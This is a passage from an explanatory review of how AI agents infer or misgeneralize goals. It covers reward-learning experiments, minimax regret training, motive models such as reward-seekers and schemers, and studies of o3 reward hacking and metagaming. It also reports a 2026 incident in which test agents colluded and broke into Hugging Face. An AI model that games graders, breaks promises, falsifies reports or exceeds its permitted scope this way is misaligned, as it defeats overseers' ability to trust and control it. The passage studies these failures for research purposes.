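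Other researchers had already made earlier models work this way. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described Schema, a program that has a model write each game's rules as code, test the code against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13% in the standard set-up. Zeng and colleagues ran low-scoring games a second time at higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which helped somewhat but can't account for most of the 82-point gain.

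Results on public games can be misleading, because people who build software to help models play can study the games first. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. This problem hardly affects Astra's scores, which come from private games and from software that wasn't made for the benchmark.

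People seem to manage with vaguer rules than models do. Liu and colleagues found descriptions that left out details such as timing or distance in half of the human runs, but in only 14% of the successful model runs. One player of tu93 said that an enemy followed their path and that they planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it stayed. A vague rule can be enough to act on, and it has fewer details to get wrong.

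In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the notes as a vindication. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. He considers it unknown how robust Astra's ability is, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### The help that a win condition gives

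The results are strong evidence that the best models can find a hidden win condition and reach it efficiently in games they have never seen, although several features of the games make this easier.

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and one careful test can settle what a key does. In a maze with a slippery floor, by contrast, a player may need dozens of moves to learn how often turning right works, and can easily mistake bad luck for evidence that their theory is wrong.

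The objectives are also ones that people can discover, because ARC Prize revised or dropped any candidate game that fewer than two testers could finish. Nobody screens the objectives of ordinary work this way, and some may leave no clues, like the deleted file ban in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Finishing a level also gives the model feedback. When the level number rises, the model can tell that something it just did was right, and this happens several times in each game if it plays well. The signal is rare and comes without an explanation, as Opus's experience with ka59 shows, but a rat in an empty maze gets no comparable feedback.

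Finally, the prompt tells the model that its goal is to win, so the model only has to work out what counts as winning. The test doesn't measure whether the model would try to win without being told to.

*ARC-AGI-3* originally described the skill more broadly, as deciding what to aim for from clues in the environment and from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The scoring doesn't reward this drive. If a model ignored the targets in ka59 and arranged the pieces in a pattern that interested it, as one agent on Cloos and colleagues' island drew figures on the ground, it would score zero. By September, ARC Prize was describing the same skill as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", which fits the test better. Testing what GPT-6.2 would aim for by itself would require a game that no arrangement of the pieces can win, and a prompt without the sentence about winning.

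## Why can correct rewards leave an agent with the wrong goal?

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what winning means, but an agent that learns from rewards doesn't. If two goals produce the same actions in every training situation, the agent can learn either one, even if the designer never rewarded a mistake.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal the designer didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for this: the agent's behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal, it does fit some other goal, and the agent is still capable of achieving the intended one. The paper counts an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training would make it good at that task.

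The capability condition excludes agents that have lost their skills and so aren't competently pursuing any goal. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of a 3D landscape upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a video-game agent that fails when its image contrast changes.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from the failure of a badly written reward. The robot whose reward left out how quickly it should escape from a maze earned all the available reward and still disappointed its designer. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized earns little reward in the new situation because it is pursuing a different goal.

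It can be hard to tell whether the rewards were correct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, gave detailed tips on shoplifting, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suspect it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like these.

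The distinction between skills and goals matters because fixing a failure in one can worsen a failure in the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of its environment and of reward. A better model of the environment makes the agent less likely to make mistakes in new places. But if its model of reward is wrong, a better model of the environment also helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

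### Two goals, one set of rewards

Suppose the designer of the T-maze gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the lamp, which is always in the right arm during training. The rewards fit more than one goal, as they did when food lay beside the lamp.

A common training method, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy's parameters *w* after each action:

$$\Delta w = \eta \, G \, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

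Here *G* is the return that followed action *a* in state *s*, *η* sets the size of the adjustment, and the gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The return determines how strongly to reinforce a right turn, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent should turn right to reach the lamp or to reach the right arm. Which cue the agent learns to rely on depends on its network. If the network learns position more easily than brightness, the agent will probably learn to go to the right arm.

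*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals have the same best policies throughout training, but in some new situation every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. The proof assumes that training may return any capable agent that does well on the training objective, so it shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

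### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks as policies. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

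The 100,000 training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

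In a second experiment, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in progressively larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another version of the maze tested whether agents pursued colour or shape. The agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went for the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if the designer wanted lines, but not if the designer wanted yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with both goals. The agents' preference for colour may also be weaker than the 89% suggests, because shrinking the picture to the 64 × 64 pixels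 that the agents receive makes lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agents may sometimes have gone for the only object they could see.

In the last of these games, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so an agent that wants keys does about as well as one that wants open chests. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless, but the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys an agent was already carrying, and some agents even tried to reach those.

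The agent may have learned about keys more easily than chests because it came across keys sooner and more often. The researchers compare this to evolution, which favours having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. This fits Singh and colleagues' simulations, in which limited agents often did better with other rewards than with a reward for fitness alone.

It isn't always clear which part of an agent to examine for its goal. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 tests. The actor's behaviour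 fitted the goal of moving right, while the critic put the most value on being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

### Partners, shields and trees

Shah and colleagues added cases from other kinds of learning. In the most striking one, which nobody had set out to create, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't told. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its recent rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong.

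An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards fit the right one better. In another game, collecting an apple earned the agent 1 point, being caught by a monster lost it 1 point, and a shield destroyed the next monster that touched it. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Training had given it points for apples and none for shields, which was evidence against wanting shields for their own sake, but going for shields had still worked well enough. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters and didn't develop the problem.

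An agent can also bring about the new situation itself. One agent learned to chop down trees in a world that held at most ten. The fewer trees were standing, the less likely a new one was to grow. The regrowth formula would give a 30% chance at each step with all ten standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, so the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably led to the same improvements. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time. This agent never stopped learning and eventually became more careful. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, it could not recover.

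The same pattern can arise without any reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown letters, such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the model asks for the value of each letter before answering. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknown letters, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples were all consistent with a rule of asking at least one question before answering.

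Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their cases to produce the failure. The cases show that the failure happens in several kinds of system, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Is the behaviour aimed at anything?

An agent that misses the coin might have another goal, or it might just be repeating moves that used to work. Langosco and colleagues give a formal test that compares two explanations of a path *τ*. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal, which they represent by a reward function *R*. In the second, it is a "device" *d*, a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes:

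$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights *η* are the prior probabilities of each goal and each rule. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its actions there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing one of the goals than if it is following one of the rules. Bayes' rule then uses the priors and the policy's actions to give a probability for each goal it might be pursuing.

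The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It compared an agent pursuing a goal, which could be any accessible square, with a device that could react only to whatever was directly in front of it. One set of paths went straight to where the goal had been in training, although the goal was now somewhere else. These paths were about eight million times as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the device explanation. Another set imitated an agent that had memorized a single route and wandered at random until it crossed that route. The test gave these paths only a 7% probability of being goal-directed.

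The test's results match common sense here, but simple programs generated all the paths, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance. To use the test on a game like CoinRun, we would have to list the possible goals and give each a prior probability, and the calculation would soon become unmanageable. The evidence that CoinRun agents want to go right therefore comes from something more like the lamp test in the T-maze, where we change one thing and see where the agent goes.

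### More than one goal

A single change can be misleading if the agent's goal varies from one scene to the next. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another. They propose that subtle features of the scene act as unintended instructions, so a slight change in the arrangement can switch the agent to a different goal.

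Similarly, across about 5,000 mazes, one trained network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and a few features of each maze helped predict which.

In the T-maze, for example, an agent might follow the lamp when the corridor is short and turn right when it is long. If we moved the lamp only in short corridors, we would wrongly conclude that the agent wanted the lamp. To find out what it does in general, we would also have to vary the corridor's length and anything else that might affect its choice, and we may not know what those other things are.

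### Training for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to include situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different actions. The difficulty is that these may be rare, and the designer may not know which they are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that would find such situations by itself. It relies on regret, the amount by which a policy *π* falls short of the best possible policy in a given level *ℓ*:

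$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over all levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \, \max_\ell \, \text{Regret}(\pi, \ell)$$

Suppose the lamp is on the left in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always turns right earns nothing in those mazes and 0.9 in the rest, so its average reward is only 0.009 below the best policy's. Training is never perfect, and if it stops once the agent is within 0.05 of the best average, it may well stop here. But the agent's regret in a maze with the lamp on the left is 0.9, even if only one maze in a million is like that, so a method that uses only the largest regret cannot accept this agent.

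Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal if the share of levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall in return that training tolerates. They also prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within the same tolerance of the smallest possible, its return is within that tolerance of the best return on any mixture of the levels covered by training.

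In practice, a second program, the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent always turns right, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the lamp on the left until the agent learns to look for it. Choosing the levels where the agent earns least wouldn't work as well. The adversary could keep picking a maze with both arms blocked, where regret is 0 because the agent earns nothing whatever it does, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

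The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents reliably pursued the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. In the first world, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.

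The best method could also edit levels to make similar ones, and it had access to the highest return possible in each level. It worked in all three worlds, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. But a designer seldom knows the highest possible return. A more realistic version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, and it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent that pursues keys is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so its estimated regret is small and the adversary doesn't choose the levels that would correct it.

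An adversary also can't replay a level that never comes up. When no levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the method worked only if its edits could create some that did. The method requires a reward that is correct even in rare situations, and a designer who never thought about a lamp on the left may not have written one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to solve this problem by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

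### Does reward become the goal?

These proxy goals are all things in the environment, such as a corner or a key. An agent might instead come to want the reward itself. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not generally expect this, because reward reinforces whatever led the agent to act, which is usually something other than a desire for reward.

In one of the essay's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processing that led up to it, which concerns rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training hasn't made it care about doing so. It even has a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

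Turner argues that training selects for wanting anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for wanting reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training should favor agents that want reward, since they should be good at getting it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, agents that want red things do as well as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

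This reply defeats the claim that agents must come to want reward, but it gives no reason to expect them to want red things instead. If both desires lead to the same actions, selection doesn't favour either. Variety in training may even favour agents that want reward. An agent that learns to solve mazes, write poems and sort rubbish meets different objects in each task, and reward is one of the few things the tasks share. Turner mentions this possibility but points out that training selects equally for agents that just want to do each task.

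Some learning methods also provably end up with a policy that maximizes reward if the agent tries everything often enough. Turner objects that a real agent would not do so, just as a person does not have to try cocaine because it would be highly rewarding.

A note added to the essay in 2023 also limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer known as gwern replied that many other algorithms do make reward their target. For example, a program that plans by searching for the moves with the highest predicted reward is trying to get reward in a fairly literal sense. It can still go wrong if its predictions are wrong, as the critic's were in CoinRun.

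Part of the disagreement is about words. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) distinguishes target states from success metrics. The robot's target state is rubbish in the bin, and reward is the success metric that trained it to pursue that state. After training ends, only the target state guides what it does. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both shape behavior at the same time.

The agent with the misleading partner is weak evidence for Turner's view. It could observe its rewards falling but kept following its partner. An agent that wanted reward and understood where it came from would have stopped. But this agent may not have understood where its rewards came from, since following its partner had worked throughout training.

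One of Turner's arguments against reward-seeking was that an agent could not think about reward early enough in training for such thoughts to be reinforced. Turner has since given up this argument because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

### Which motives survive training?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a way to compare these possibilities. They start from "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To compare motives, we ask what an AI with each motive would do in training, and whether that behaviour would preserve the motive.

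Several different motives pass this test. A reward-seeker wants reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes by which training strengthens a motive. A schemer wants something it can get only after training, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that people will deploy it. The last possibility, called a kludge, is a collection of narrower motives that together earn as much reward as a reward-seeker or schemer would. The mixtures that Dorn and colleagues found are a modest example of a kludge.

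The designer's intended goal earns as much reward as other goals only if the rewards are correct. For example, suppose a programming agent is rewarded for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. An agent that wants to write correct programs will fail the faulty tests, so training favours agents that pass them.

Several motives can survive training equally well, so other factors must determine which one an agent ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations that favour different motives. A single general motive may take up less of a network than many special ones. Narrow habits are quicker to use, because they don't require the agent to work out how to get reward. There are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers if each goal is about equally likely. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so the model is more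 useful for listing possible motives than for predicting which one an agent will have.

The candidates do lead to different predictions. The table shows where each agent would go in the T-maze if it knew where the reward was:

| What the agent wants | Lamp and reward both right | Lamp and reward both left | Lamp right, reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right arm | right | right | right |
| The lamp | right | left | right |
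| Reward | right | left | left |
| To be put to use later | right | left | wherever it thinks will get it chosen |

The second situation exposes the agent that wants the right arm, and regret-based training would correct it, but the other three agents still can't be told apart. If the designer wants the agent to reach the lamp, correct rewards always come with reaching it, so an agent that wants reward has no regret in any level. Correct rewards alone can therefore never train an agent out of wanting reward. Only the third situation can reveal that motive, but the reward there is wrong by the designer's standard, so training on it would make the problem worse.

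Developers can still use such a situation as a test, without training on the result. Mallen and Shlegeris describe experiments in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will try to remove its reward-seeking afterward. An AI with the intended goal refuses, and so does one that mainly wants to be deployed. Testing AIs before release therefore tends to remove open reward-seekers but may leave the most capable schemers.

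In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen stresses that the model omits how an AI's motives may change when it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other AIs. The model also largely leaves out the order of events. Order can matter because an agent penalized early for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler kind that would have been rewarded. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies these effects by comparing agents from more than 100 training sequences.

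The test with the lamp on one side and the reward on the other works only on an agent that has information about where its reward comes from. A CoinRun agent receives only an image of the level, but a language model can have a good deal of information about how people train and score it.

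## Do language-model agents learn to pursue the score instead of the task?

When someone sets a task and scores the result, the scoring rule is evidence of what they want. An agent that is good at inferring objectives may therefore also infer what earns points. Suppose a user gives a model some automatic tests and asks it for a program that sorts a list of names. One test passes only if "de Souza" comes before "Evans". Many programming languages put capital letters first by default, so the user presumably wants the program to ignore capitalization. The request didn't mention this, so the model does a better job if it learns it from the test.

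Now suppose another test mistakenly expects "Cole" to come before "Baker". A model that uses the tests as a clue to what the user wants will sort the names correctly, fail this test and point out the mistake. A model that pursues only a passing score will add a special rule for Cole and Baker. If every test is correct, the two models may write the same program.

A grader is the program or model that scores an AI's work, and reward hacking is earning points through a flaw in the scoring. A reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. To identify one, we need a situation like the T-maze with the lamp on one side and the reward on the other. Researchers can create such a situation for a language model by changing what it believes about its grader.

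### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Telling a model in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and the user another is an obvious but unreliable way to test whether it pursues the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) shows why. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A model that cared about the user would do this, but so would one that expected the testers to reward siding with the user.

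The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so a model could not copy a behaviour from them.

A change in behaviour would still be ambiguous if the documents covered only the grader. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to users preferring comprehensions over loops, two ways of building a list in Python, and expects graders and users to agree 80% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards comprehensions raises the probability that users prefer them to 80%. A model that aims only to please users will then write more comprehensions, as a reward-seeker would.

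Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by giving the two parties opposite preferences and training two copies of each model. For one copy, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops; for the other, the preferences were reversed. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ comes from the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions and $R_2$ from the copy whose grader prefers loops. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a behaviour is very rare or very common. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% counts about as much as one from 40% to 78%.

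To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but small differences on this measure should be treated with caution.

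They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of training that rewarded capabilities, before any safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot, covering three coding-style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so they had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

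A preference for one coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
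| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted tasks finished. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both conditions. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

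This is good evidence that the late snapshot treated the grader's preferences as more than a clue, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked, so a negative result from a new model would be hard to interpret. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

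### From one exploit to wider misconduct

A model can also exploit its grader out of habit, the way an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without learning to pursue the score.

The AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained two models with rewards for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues tested whether the models had learned anything more general than this trick. They gave both models the same documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing test files. If editing test files were only a habit, it should not have made the models' choice of list depend more on which kind the grader preferred.

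The model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive. On short tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood separately had the impression that Kimi absorbed the training less, so habit may explain more of its cheating.

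According to Højmark and colleagues, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave evidence that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more often in situations unlike those in training. Their explanation is that such training pushes a model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

Developers can partly prevent the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer means defying them. Models trained with this method, called inoculation prompting, can still generalize badly. The action and the reward are the same with or without the instruction, so what a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on what it infers its developers want.

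OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 snapshots from the capabilities stage and found no misconduct. Successful reward hacking had been very rare in that part of o3's training, so this is consistent with the Anthropic result. But later snapshots reasoned more about graders than earlier ones, so such reasoning can grow without the broad change in behaviour that Anthropic observed.

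### What models write about graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who described these o3 results on OpenAI's research blog, call such reasoning metagaming, a term for players using knowledge from outside a game to decide what their characters do. They used another model to look for it in o3's written reasoning and found that it increased during the capabilities stage, both in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks. The share of safety-test runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

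During training, o3 began to reason more about being evaluated only when it had a reason to do badly on purpose. In one version of a test, it learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its release. In another, scoring below the threshold would prevent its release, and this reasoning did not increase. If the reasoning were just a verbal habit, it would probably have increased in both versions.

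A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. In another test, o3 had to send a safety board a copy of answers it had given in private, and could change them to seem less interested in power. Its reasoning about oversight increased during training, but its rate of misconduct ended close to its starting level. Some of that reasoning may have been o3 trying to work out what the task required.

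A comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models that often find a way to interpret the harmful action as what the developers wanted. Such a model has either misjudged the objective or found an excuse for what it was going to do anyway, and its written reasoning may not show which.

The texts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to graders or overseers as training went on. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming at all.

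In some cases, language-model agents fairly clearly pursue the score instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues quote a late o3 snapshot that a user asked for an odd number but that could see the grader rewarded even ones. It disregarded the request and gave an even number. They chose this example because it was striking, but they also report that in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

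Models can also take a grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, describes rates of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was therefore using what it knew about the grader to earn reward, but it may have used this knowledge only as a clue to what the task was.

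### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' motives. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

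The agents' objective was stated. Each agent had instructions to break into a test program through one particular flaw and to use no other method. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

An impossible task, like a mistaken test, can show whether an agent is pursuing the task or the score. An agent that cared about the task could have reported that it was impossible. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

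METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the motives overlap, since agents might also have learned how the scoring worked from records of other attempts. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that the classifier often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

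One mistake the agents made is more informative than the labels. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed, but they spent days trying to satisfy the check they expected. Like the late o3 snapshot, they acted on what they believed about the scoring.

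The agents probably didn't think OpenAI wanted this. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that their actions were unintended. It found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to get information for the others. Several believed their own score was already lost, so they had little to lose, but some also wrote about helping their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. Their goal may therefore have been closer to getting every agent's tasks passed, or they may have had a mixture of motives.

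The investigation can't show how common such motives are, because METR studied only those of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents that had found other agents' messages. METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

### Away from the test

All of this evidence comes from training or tests, where there is usually a score to think about. Metagaming appears rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 showed less awareness of graders when the setting resembled ordinary use. A model could therefore pursue the score on a programming test and behave quite differently when helping somebody write a letter.

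Later training also changes how models behave in tests, though not consistently. Between the end of capabilities training and release, o3's rate of falsifying records in one test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the test that gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

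o3's improvement in the records test may mean that safety training gave it better reasons to be honest, or that it learned graders reward honesty and stopped writing about graders. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which. The low figures from ordinary use have the same problem, because they count only the reasoning that models wrote down.

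## Does what an agent learned before reward shape the goals it acquires?

The o3 snapshots behaved differently after training on invented memos about their graders because they already tended to please a grader and now had new information about how to do it. Usually an agent acquires the knowledge before the goal. A language model learns to predict a vast amount of text during pretraining, before it receives any reward, and the mice in the virtual corridors learned what the walls looked like without ever getting water there as a reward. When reward is introduced, the agent's goal has to be formed from distinctions it can already make.

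### How earlier learning could steer a goal

Suppose two agents start training in the T-maze, where the lamp is always on the right and the agent is rewarded for reaching it. One has already explored mazes with lamps in various places, so its network distinguishes lit arms from dark ones. The other has explored mazes without lamps and can only tell left from right.

The agent that has never seen a lamp soon turns right every time, because the right arm is the only thing it can connect with the reward. It could still learn to detect lamps, but it already earns every reward, so further training hardly changes it. If we then move the lamp to the left arm, this agent still runs straight to the right arm, which is now dark, because it knows the layout well. The agent that knows about lamps could connect the reward with the lamp, the right arm or a mixture of both, depending on which its network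 uses more easily. Earlier learning therefore affects both which goals an agent can acquire and how competently it pursues the one it acquires.

### Red crosses and blue diamonds

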